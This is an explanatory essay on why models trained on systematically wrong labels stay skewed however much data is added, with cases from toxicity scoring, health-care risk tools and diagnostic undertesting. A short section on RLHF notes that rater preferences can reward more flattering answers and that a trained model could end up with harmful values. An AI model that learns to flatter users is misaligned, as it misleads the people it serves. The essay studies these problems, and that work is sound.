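# Why models trained on misrepresented concepts give systematically skewed outputs, even with large training data

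## What it means for data to misrepresent a concept

Many machine-learning models learn from examples labeled with an answer, such as a photograph tagged "dog" or a loan file marked repaid or defaulted. These answers stand in for something people care about, but often match it only loosely. Hospital billing records show what a patient's care cost, which is a poor guide to how ill the patient was. A vote between two chatbot replies shows only which one the voter liked. A model trained on such records tends to err in a consistent direction, and can keep doing so however many records the developer collects. People disagree about how much of the problem a larger dataset, a cleaner dataset or a more capable model will fix.

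### The case of "toxic" comments

In 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API, a free service that scores how "toxic" a short piece of text is, from 0 to 1. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the service. The review lets us separate a concept, a definition, a label and an output that were all called "toxicity".

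The concept is what the people who build or use the model want it to track, which here is roughly speech that damages a conversation or the people in it. Measurement theory calls this a construct. Nobody can observe it directly in a comment, and what it covers depends on the setting. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of "you are awful at this", which may count as toxic in an online game because it insults another player, but may not under a hate-speech policy because it targets no protected group.

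The builders choose the definition. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity covered comments that are rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of a discussion. The second condition narrows the concept, perhaps wrongly, because toxic content can hold readers as well as repel them. Hartmann and colleagues point to an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds led them to spend less time there.

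A label is the value the dataset records for a comment. Jigsaw's public definition required both rudeness and an expected effect on readers, but under its instructions, raters could apply the label for either one alone. The model therefore learned from labels that did not match the definition its users were reading.

Perspective outputs a score for each comment without any information about who wrote it or to whom. Jigsaw normalised the scores against an artificial mix of text, half toxic and half harmless, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that eight in ten readers would object.

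In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Other researchers later found that the service over-flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs. Jigsaw went on to train on 38 million records, but a 2025 study found that the service still rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. These errors are systematic, but outsiders cannot tell whether the raters, their instructions or the choice of text caused them, because Jigsaw never documented who its raters were.

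### Kinds of error

Perspective is a product of supervised training, in which a program adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels that raters gave a set of examples, the training data. Developers hold back further examples, the test data, and count how often the model matches labels that weren't used in training. This check is weak because both sets usually come from the same raters working under the same instructions, so a model that has learned the raters' habits will do well on the test. Hartmann and colleagues make this point about the many toxicity benchmarks that inherit Jigsaw's own labelling scheme, where a high score shows that a model follows the scheme rather than that it measures toxicity.

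A proxy label measures something related to the concept but not identical to it. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies measurement theory from the social sciences to such cases. Income is a common proxy for socioeconomic status, but it understates the status of an artist with a large fortune and low earnings. Arrests are a proxy for crimes, but they include false arrests and omit crimes that led to no arrest. Labels that look straightforward can also be proxies. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), a machine-learning textbook, gives the example of "defaulting on a loan". In one US Federal Reserve dataset, the default variable records whether someone has been at least 90 days late on an account, or has acquired a public record item or a new collection account.

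Labels can also be plain mistakes, and then the pattern of the mistakes matters as much as their number. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with height. Suppose someone measures a person $N$ times with a ruler. Each reading is the true height $h$ plus an error:

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

If the errors average out to zero, the mean of the readings approaches $h$ as $N$ grows. Random label errors do this because they don't depend on the example and favour no direction, as when a tired rater misclicks. Heights taken from dating profiles contain a systematic label error. Both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, so the mean of a million profiles will be very stable but too high, especially for men. A model can learn this error because it follows a pattern in the examples.

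A dataset can mislead even when every label in it is correct. A bank learns who repays only among the people it lends to, so it has no repayment records for the applicants it turned away, who might have repaid at a different rate. This is a coverage gap, in which cases that exist in the world are missing or rare in the data for reasons connected with the outcome. A toxicity dataset would have one if its collectors searched for abuse and so gathered few friendly messages that mention being gay.

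### Agreement is not accuracy

In measurement theory, a good measurement has both reliability and construct validity. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree, and construct validity is how well they capture the intended concept. A spelling test that ranks pupils the same way every week is reliable, but it may still be a poor measure of how well they write.

Unreliable measurements tend to be easy to spot. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, whom a statistical model of "teacher effectiveness" scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Anyone can see that something is wrong with those scores, even without a theory of good teaching. Measurements that are invalid but reliable are harder to spot. If two models of criminal risk both use arrests as their proxy for crime, their scores will probably correlate, and someone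 who treats the correlation as confirmation will have what Jacobs and Wallach call "a false sense of security".

Human raters can produce the same effect. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find the anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). If a developer recruited raters only from the high end of that scale, the raters would probably agree with each other, so their labels would look more consistent than a mixed group's while systematically understating the offence. Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts with raters' judgements of how racist the posts were. The scores correlated somewhat more strongly with the judgements of people high on the scale (0.29)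 than with those of people low on it (0.17), but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers call the analysis a pilot.

A contested concept may have no single true label, so no group of raters necessarily has the true answer. Judging whether the labels are valid then requires specifying whose sense of "toxic" the model should track, and high agreement among raters cannot settle that choice.

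Developers now often replace human raters with AI models, and the models agree with each other too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had several AI judges grade nine sets of items that people had already rated, ranging from learners' essays to chatbot replies. On all seven sets that used graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For the essays, average agreement was 0.38 among the judges and 0.18 between judges and humans, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Noisy human labels or a shared habit of marking strictly could account for that gap. The judges' shared mistakes are stronger evidence that their errors are not independent. On the items where one judge, a classifier named Jev, was most confidently wrong, the other judges gave the same answer 96.0% of the time; independent errors would have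 produced about 50%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many language models and found that the overlap in mistakes is larger among more accurate ones. Agreement among three good models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent raters would be.

### The claim and the opposing hope

Hardt and Recht write that "a poor target variable cannot be ironed out with additional data." The target variable, or label, is what the model learns to predict. They argue that if it is flawed, more data only makes the model better at capturing the flaw, and that higher-quality or more diverse data doesn't fix the problem either. Some fairness checks also fail because they measure the model's errors against the same flawed target.

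Hardt and Recht's claim about quality is plainly right when a developer hires more diligent raters to apply Jigsaw's "or" instruction, because those raters will produce the same wrong labels with less noise. A developer who rewrites the instruction so that the labels come closer to the concept has also improved the data in the ordinary sense, but has done so by changing the target, which is what Hardt and Recht want people to do. Much of the disagreement over whether "better data" helps is about which of these two changes people mean.

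There is a serious argument that large datasets can make up for bad labels, partly because errors can average out. ALIGN, a model that links pictures to text, learned from more than a billion web images with whatever descriptions came attached, without the expensive cleaning that was then customary. It set new records on standard tests, and *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (2021) concluded that the scale of the data "can make up for its noise". The explanation in *A Survey on Self-supervised Contrastive Learning for Multimodal Text-Image Analysis* (2025) is that the volume of data lets a model find the consistent patterns while the errors in mislabelled examples cancel out. The argument might extend to slanted labels if a dataset draws on many groups of raters whose slants point in different directions, since some of those slants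 should also cancel.

The hope also rests on what a capable model has already learned. A model trained on a large share of human writing has processed many descriptions of cruelty, so a few thousand imperfect labels might serve mainly to indicate which concept the developer has in mind. Some evidence fits this picture. Anthropic trained its model Claude on a small set of chats in which it advised users on ethical dilemmas. Its rate of misbehaviour then fell to zero on a very different test, in which the model itself faced a dilemma and could act using software tools.

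Neither result quite addresses the disputed case. Mismatched web captions are mostly random errors, which averaging removes, but averaging would not remove an error shared by a billion captions. Anthropic's experiment shows that good examples can affect a model's behavior far beyond their subject, but it did not test whether a model can overcome the errors in bad ones.

Casanova and colleagues came closer to testing that, though their models were applying labels, not learning from them. They gave nine language models five collections of comments, each with its own definition of "toxic", "hateful" or "offensive". The models did better when their own account of the concept already resembled the collection's definition. Better prompts corrected only 34.8% of the models' errors. When given a definition that was wrong for the task, the models shifted towards it and remained as confident as before.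 So a model's prior understanding of a concept matters, but it can be wrong, and a bad instruction can override it.

### Good behaviour as a concept

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, have a particular reason to worry about labels. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. They then ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict which answer people will prefer, and adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A chatbot can get much of what it learns about being "helpful" or "harmless" from this last stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

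Helpfulness is a concept like toxicity, but a harder one. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith define it as care for people's "deep interests and intentions" and expressly exclude merely pleasing the user. Raters click on whichever of two answers they prefer after a short look. Their choice is a proxy label for helpfulness, which is probably good when one answer is clearly better but doubtful when the worse answer is more flattering.

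Raters may also mean different things by the same word. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each could make the same choices a month later and so pass a test of reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that averaging works where raters share an understanding of the question, hold stable views and have a fair way to express them. They think many routine comparisons meet these conditions, but judgements about values often do not. In their experiments on two datasets of human ratings, dropping the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases and moved the average rating by 13.2 points out of 100. If the inconsistency had been random, the averages should have moved much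 less. Filtering out inconsistent raters would still leave those who consistently answer the wrong question.

Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that training is still far from perfect, so a given version of Claude "could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views". Such a fault is harder to catch than a bad toxicity score, which an editor can check by reading the comment. A rater who has to choose between two long answers about tax law may have no practical way of checking either.

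## How the gap between labels and the world arises

A dataset can mislead because its builders chose the wrong thing to predict, nobody checked the outcome for some of the people in it, whole groups are missing, or the categories or raters did not suit the cases. These faults lose different information and bias the labels in different directions. Many of the best-documented examples come from health care, where researchers can often compare a label with a blood test or other evidence of how ill a patient was.

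### Cost in place of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Because this help is expensive, they use software to pick out the patients who would gain most from it, on the assumption that these are the sickest. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used. They could examine its inputs, the label it learned from, its scores and what later happened to the patients, which is unusual for a commercial product. They compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

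The tool used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the cost of their care the following year. The hospital used that prediction as a measure of need. It automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Cost seemed a reasonable choice because sicker patients tend to cost more, insurers already hold precise figures, and one purpose of the programmes is to save money. It was also the industry's usual choice. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

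Judged by cost, the tool treated both groups alike. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, and white patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and more severe diabetes. The researchers calculated that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

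Both comparisons can be right because the health system spends less on Black patients who are equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. Matching patients on their specific illnesses narrowed the difference to $1,144. A smaller share of the spending on Black patients went to specialists and planned hospital surgery, and a larger share went to emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain these differences. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, the demands of work, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

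The label therefore measured only the care people received, so it understated the needs of anyone who went without care they needed, which happened more often to Black patients. A model that predicted cost more accurately would have had the same fault. The manufacturer found the bias beyond this one hospital when it repeated the analysis on its national dataset of 3.7 million patients.

### What a different label changed

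Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the effect on the programme. In the group above the 97th percentile, they replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients who had scored just below the cutoff, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures how far the tool was from treating equally sick patients equally, not the effect of using a new label.

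To test how changing the label would affect the results, the researchers trained three models on the hospital's own data, using the same method and without race as an input. One learned to predict total cost, another "avoidable" cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

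| Label used in training | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. A developer comparing the models on overall accuracy would have had little reason to think the label mattered, because their predictions correlated highly and each model predicted the outcomes it had not been trained on reasonably well.

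Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been picked at random. Enrolling the same number of patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to replace the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, using data the manufacturer already held and leaving the rest of the tool unchanged. Under the original label, Black patients in the national dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new label reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

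### Why developers settle for a proxy

Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a label. That seems to underrate conventional validation, which ordinarily includes comparing a proxy with other measures of the same concept. Such a comparison revealed the error. The problem may be that developers rarely hold labels to the same standard as a model's accuracy.

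In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care about how they had decided what to predict in past projects. Most had started from the data they already had, and had weighed validity against practical matters such as how easy the model would be to maintain. They were flexible about validity, but several had a fixed minimum for predictive performance. One would go ahead only if a model reached 0.7 on a common accuracy measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a target fell short of such a minimum, they often swapped it for another. This practice favours outcomes that are easy to predict, whether or not they are close to the concept. For instance, one participant chose to predict heart problems instead of kidney problems as a measure of diabetes outcomes because the predictions were better, even though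 the measure was less valid.

High accuracy can also hide a skew in the output. Another participant built an automatic essay marker using the field's most prominent accuracy measure, and found that the more accurate model never awarded the top mark of six. Some students submitted as many as 60 attempts to get that mark. The study had 15 participants, recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so it cannot show how common these habits are, but it does show how a weak label can survive a careful development process.

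### Diagnoses that nobody made

Even the count of chronic conditions that improved the health-care tool is a proxy, because it relies on diagnoses in medical records, which require seeing a doctor. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) examines how this affects predictions of diabetes, using data on about 18,000 adults from a US health survey between 2011 and 2018. Participants reported whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes, and they also took a blood test that could reveal undiagnosed cases.

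Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model to predict a doctor's diagnosis from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. They then compared its estimates with a fuller label that counted anyone with either a diagnosis or a positive blood test. The model underestimated risk in every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. The researchers think unequal access to doctors is part of the reason. Missed diagnoses only mislabel sick people as healthy, never the reverse, so collecting more records of diagnoses would not cancel the error.

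The model made these errors even though it had each person's race as an input. Adding race does correct a similar-looking error. When the researchers trained a model on the fuller label without race, it again underestimated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic people, but overestimated it for white people. In their example, a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 would have an estimated risk of about 1.15%, when the true rate among Asian patients with that estimate is close to 2%. Screening is generally worthwhile above 1.5%, so this patient would wrongly go unscreened. Adding race removed the systematic error because the training labels already contained the difference between the groups. A dataset of doctors' diagnoses doesn't contain the undiagnosed cases, so extra inputs can't recover them.

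### Tests that nobody ordered

Hospitals do not test everyone as that survey did. A doctor orders a test for a patient who seems to need it, and developers of tools that predict sepsis or hospital infections often use the results as labels. They commonly record untested patients as negative. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, describe what follows when doctors test some groups less than others. Let $y$ be 1 if a patient has the condition and $t$ be 1 if a doctor tests for it. If the test is accurate, the recorded label is

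$$\tilde{y} = t \times y$$

so every error is a sick patient whom the dataset lists as healthy. Suppose that 10% of patients in each of two groups have an infection, and that doctors test 80% of the infected patients in one group but only 50% in the other. The records will show infection rates of 8% and 5%. A model that can tell the groups apart will learn a difference in risk that does not exist. If doctors then follow its advice, they will test the neglected group even less, and the next set of records will understate its infections further.

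Developers could train only on patients who had the test, but those patients are often a small, unusual minority, and the model might not work for anyone else. Recording untested patients as negative avoids that problem but makes some of the labels false.

Unequal testing makes a model less accurate for the undertested group only under some conditions. Chang and colleagues studied these conditions using mathematical proofs, which relied on simplified assumptions, and simulated patients. They measured accuracy by how reliably a model ranked sick patients above healthy ones. If two groups have the same characteristics and the same risks, the model can't distinguish them, and no gap in accuracy appears. If one group is at higher risk, a gap appears when doctors undertest that group, and widens as they test it less. Undertesting the lower-risk group had little effect in the simulations. Accuracy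 within the two groups differed by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when doctors missed nearly all of the lower-risk group's cases. A gap can also arise when an illness has different signs in the two groups, as heart attacks may in women and men, and doctors' reasons for ordering a test do not match those signs.

A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still underestimate every patient's risk, which does harm wherever a fixed threshold decides who gets help.

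Chang and colleagues also looked for unequal testing in MIMIC-IV, a set of hospital records widely used in medical AI research. It covers emergency and intensive-care admissions at one US medical centre, including about 338,000 admissions of white patients and 80,000 of Black patients. Black patients were significantly less likely to have several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. These differences don't prove undertesting, since the two groups may not have had the same need for the tests, but they are a reason to be cautious about treating a missing result as a normal one.

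### Decisions that shape the record

Testing is one of many decisions that affect what a dataset can contain. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, set out a general scheme for tools that help people make decisions. They write $Y^*$ for the outcome that the decision-maker cares about and $Y$ for the label in the data, and call any systematic difference between them target variable bias. It has five sources:

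- *Outcome measurement error*: the label is a poor measure of the concept, as when a manager's review stands in for job performance.
- *Intervention effects*: an earlier decision changed the outcome. A school tutors the pupils most likely to fail, and some of them pass. The record then contains the pass and not the failure that the tutoring prevented.
- *Selective labels*: the outcome is visible only after one of the possible decisions, as with the bank that has no repayment records for the applicants it turned away.
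- *Selection bias*: past decisions depended on people's characteristics, so some groups are over- or under-represented among the known outcomes.
- *Confounding*: something outside the dataset influenced both the decision and the outcome. A doctor might treat a patient because of an alarming heart trace that the dataset does not include.

These sources interact. Undertesting begins as selective labels and becomes measurement error when a developer records the missing results as "negative". Selection bias makes selective labels more damaging because the people with unknown outcomes then differ from the rest. Confounding makes both harder to correct, since standard statistical methods for doing so rely on knowing what drove the decisions.

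The direction of the error depends on its source. Intervention effects make risk look too low, particularly for the people whom an intervention helps most. A model trained on the school's records could therefore advise against tutoring the pupils who gain most from it. The care programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied might likewise have improved the health of patients with high scores, but their checks ruled out a large effect. Selective labels can make a group look safer or riskier than it is, depending on whom earlier decision-makers turned away.

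Guerdan and colleagues recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment for spotting such problems before training a model. You imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what would still worry you. For example, a perfect predictor of next year's medical costs would still rank a sick patient who cannot get to a clinic below a healthier one who can.

### Groups missing from the data

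People may also be missing from a dataset for reasons that have little to do with the outcome. A study of leading speech-recognition systems found that they made twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white ones. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues think the developers probably had too few recordings of Black speakers. The labels in such a dataset may all be correct, but the data contain little evidence of how the missing group differs, so the model treats its members as if they resembled everyone else.

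A large difference can have serious consequences. A polygenic score estimates a person's disease risk by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Adebamowo and colleagues cite an analysis in which scores derived from people of European ancestry were on average several times more accurate for Europeans than for people of African ancestry. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to genetic distance from the original sample. A score that passes every check on the original data can therefore still give inaccurate risk estimates for people of other ancestries.

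Researchers may nevertheless blame too much discrimination on missing groups. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) altered the training data in seven datasets, on subjects including income, credit, reoffending and medical images. In some runs they removed part or all of a disadvantaged group. In others they kept the group but changed some of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They also varied how easily a model could infer group membership from the other inputs. Removing people led to less discrimination than researchers usually assume. False labels did far more damage when combined with inputs that revealed group membership.

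One plausible explanation is that a model can apply what it learns from the majority to a smaller group when the same signs predict the same outcomes in both. False labels teach it a difference between the groups that doesn't exist, and it can apply that difference when the inputs reveal who belongs to the smaller group. Learning from the majority fails in cases like polygenic scores, where the relationship between signs and outcomes changes between populations. The experiments are also limited because the test data excluded only the errors that the researchers had added, so any bias in the original labels remained. Still, they suggest that a developer who recruits more people from a neglected group but labels them by the same faulty method could be reducing underrepresentation while leaving the larger problem of false labels in place.

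### Categories that do not fit

Sometimes a dataset includes a group under a label that obscures relevant information about it. "African" may refer to genetic ancestry, geography or how people describe themselves, and it covers populations that differ from one another. A score that works in one "African" sample could therefore fail in another. Adebamowo and colleagues use the term "descriptor sedimentation" for what happens when a category devised for one purpose becomes established in a database and later users take it for a fact of nature. The dataset then doesn't record the variation within the category. Since people can differ from the typical member of their category in any direction, the error has no single direction across the category, though it may be consistent for a particular subgroup.

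Some clinical tools adjust their results for a patient's race as though it were a biological measurement, which can change who gets a referral or a treatment. Adebamowo and colleagues want medicine to keep considering race, because it can be a useful sign of exposure to pollution or of unequal treatment. But they want developers to state which of these roles it plays in a model, since an adjustment that makes sense for one may be wrong for another.

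Expert grading scales are categories too, and they can discard information that patients care about. Radiologists use a standard scale to grade the severity of knee damage on X-rays. Adebamowo and colleagues describe a study that trained a model to predict patients' reported pain from knee X-rays. The model's measure of severity accounted for substantially more of the racial disparity in pain than the standard grades did. The X-rays evidently contained signs of painful damage that the scale left out. For this purpose, patients' reports were a better label than radiologists' grades, even though they may look less objective.

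### Raters as measuring instruments

When people label text or images, their answers don't alter what they are labelling, so of the five sources in *Ground(less) Truth* only measurement error applies. It has several parts of its own. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat each label as a measurement, much as a survey researcher treats an answer to a questionnaire. For rater $i$, item $j$ and occasion $t$, they write

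$$Y^*_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $Y^*$ is the rater's underlying tendency to give the correct label, and $\mu_j$ is the item's true label. A further step converts $Y^*$ into a probability. The other terms are sources of error.

Instance difficulty, $\beta_j$, is a property of the item. The sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" is hard for everyone because "that can talk" could describe either the bird or the cage. Annotator bias, $\rho_i$, is a rater's stable tendency. Someone without medical knowledge might always reject the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. Situational noise, $\sigma_{ijt}$, covers lapses, such as when a tired rater gets a question about Venus wrong after answering it correctly the day before.

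Repeating the task averages out only situational noise. Hiring more raters averages out their individual tendencies, but only if these don't all skew in the same direction. Neither helps with items that all raters misjudge in the same direction.

The equation assumes that each item has one true label. For contested concepts, Chew and colleagues let the truth vary by rater:

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

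The added term, $\delta_{ij}$, is a stable difference in how one rater understands one item. Two people may consistently disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive without either being careless. The term also covers judgement that depends on the example, such as a rater's leniency only about insults to a particular group. Leniency about everything would instead give the rater a high or low $\rho_i$. The mathematics cannot be used to determine whether the selective leniency is a legitimate reading or a prejudice.

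To test the framework, Chew and colleagues analysed an existing dataset in which four people had labelled 500 pairs of sentences. The labellers decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the same four people judged all the labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

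When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the error rate varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale), less between raters (0.30) and least between occasions (0.22). The odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, but this figure is partly circular because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels. Features they could measure independently, such as sentence length and shared words, explained almost nothing.

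The pattern reversed when they counted as errors only the labels that raters later rejected as their own mistakes. Almost all the variation was now between raters (1.19) rather than between items (0.05). Raters were also somewhat less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items, where other people disagreed with them.

Chew and colleagues modelled how often raters accepted one another's labels. Acceptance was typically around 90%, but some raters were much stricter than others (1.08) and some items were harder to agree on (0.97). Certain pairs of raters also accepted each other's reasoning more readily than their general strictness would predict (0.48), a pattern the researchers call relational alignment. They conclude that the task fits individual truths better than a single shared one, and that the results count against the "folk wisdom that more or better data would resolve the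 disagreement".

The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Every figure about differences between raters comes from four people, and the items mattered almost as much as the raters' strictness and about twice as much as the pairings. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two raters may also agree because they share a bad habit, such as assuming that sentences with many words in common mean the same thing. Such a habit would be a systematic label error, and people who compare chatbot answers may have similar habits.

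## What a model learns when its labels are systematically wrong

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the recorded labels. The calculation doesn't use the true values, because the dataset doesn't contain them. We can therefore predict what a model will learn when its labels are wrong, at least if it is flexible and has plenty of data.

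### The average of the records

A common choice is squared loss, the square of the gap between output and label. Consider all the patients who share some input $x$, such as the same age and blood pressure. Each has a true value $y$ and a recorded label $\tilde{y}$, which may differ. If the model gives all of them the output $f$, its average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\tilde{y}-f)^2 \mid x\right] = \left(f-\tilde{m}(x)\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\tilde{y}\mid x)$$

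where $\tilde{m}(x)$ is the average recorded label at $x$. The last term is the scatter of the labels around their average, which no output can change. The other term is zero when $f$ equals $\tilde{m}(x)$ and positive otherwise, so the best possible output is the average recorded label. A model that started out with the average true value, $m(x)$, would have a higher loss wherever the two averages differ, and further training would move it away from the right answer.

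Most classifiers use log loss instead, and so do language models when they learn to predict the next word. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. If a share $q$ of the patients at $x$ have a positive label, a model that gives them all the probability $f$ has an average loss of

$$-q\log f-(1-q)\log(1-f)$$

The slope of this expression, $-q/f+(1-q)/(1-f)$, is zero only at $f=q$. So here too the model learns the recorded share.

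Real datasets rarely contain many examples with identical inputs, so the model has to average the labels of similar ones. As the dataset grows, it can use examples closer to $x$, and their average label approaches $\tilde{m}(x)$. This argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to give a different output wherever the average differs, and that training reaches the lowest loss. A large model with little data may memorise individual labels instead, and some models do not fully reach $\tilde{m}(x)$, so they reproduce only part of the labelling error.

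A simulation in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, by Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), shows a learner close to this limit. A straight line separated the truly positive points from the truly negative ones, so each point's true probability of being positive was either 0 or 1. The researchers then flipped labels at random, with a chance near one half beside the line and a smaller one further away, much as human raters make more mistakes on borderline cases. They trained an algorithm called Isotron on 5,000 of these points. Its output closely matched the probabilities of the recorded labels, which change gradually across the line, although the true probabilities jump from 0 to 1 there.

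Halbert White proved the general result in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, which the journal Econometrica published in 1982. Maximum likelihood means choosing the model parameters $\theta$ that make the data most probable, and minimising log loss is one case of it. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, gives a short derivation. With enough data, the average log-likelihood of a model $f_\theta$ approaches

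$$\mathbb{E}_g[\log f_\theta] = \mathbb{E}_g[\log g] - D_{KL}(g\,\|\,f_\theta)$$

Here $g$ is the distribution that produced the data, and $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from it. The parameters don't affect the first term on the right, so the most likely parameters are those that minimise the divergence. The estimate therefore converges to the available model closest to $g$, even if none matches it.

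White's theorem covers models of the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. When the labels are wrong, $g$ is the process that produced the records, including its mistakes. A more flexible model can get closer to $g$, but this does not bring $g$ any closer to the concept.

### An error that more records do not shrink

Let $\hat{f}_n(x)$ be the output of a model trained on $n$ examples. Its distance from the average true value has two parts:

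$$\hat{f}_n(x)-m(x) = \left[\hat{f}_n(x)-\tilde{m}(x)\right] + \left[\tilde{m}(x)-m(x)\right]$$

The first bracket is sampling error, which comes from the limited number of records and shrinks as $n$ grows. The second is the gap between the recorded average and the true one, and it does not depend on $n$.

Suppose a condition affects 40% of each of two groups. The records for group A are complete, but those for group B miss two fifths of the cases, so the recorded rate there is 0.6 × 40% = 24%. A model whose only input is the person's group will learn 40% for group A and 24% for group B. With $n$ records for group B, the typical sampling error for that group is $\sqrt{0.24\times0.76/n}$. The table compares this error with the error from the labels, in percentage points.

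| Records from group B | Typical sampling error | Error from the labels | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 | 16 | 16.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 16 | 16.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.043 | 16 | 16.0 |

Collecting ten thousand times as many records reduces the total error by about 3%. The labels are the larger source of error from the eighth record onwards.

More data also makes the wrong answer look more certain. If 6 people out of 25 have a positive record, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 41%, which still includes the true rate. With 10,000 records at the same proportion, the interval narrows to about 23.2% to 24.8%. It now excludes the true rate, so a developer relying on the larger dataset would have good statistical reason to reject the correct figure.

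*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar breakdown but measures error against each patient's actual outcome. This adds an irreducible part, because patients with identical inputs can have different outcomes. Label errors affect only the other two parts, which statisticians call bias (the 16 points in the example) and variance. Random label errors mostly raise the variance, so a developer needs more records to reach the same precision.

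Leaving group membership out of the model's inputs would not remove this bias. If the groups are the same size and the model has no other inputs, it will predict 32% for everybody, which is 8 points too low for both groups. If other inputs reveal who belongs to group B, the model can still predict 24% for that group.

### Labels that flip at fixed rates

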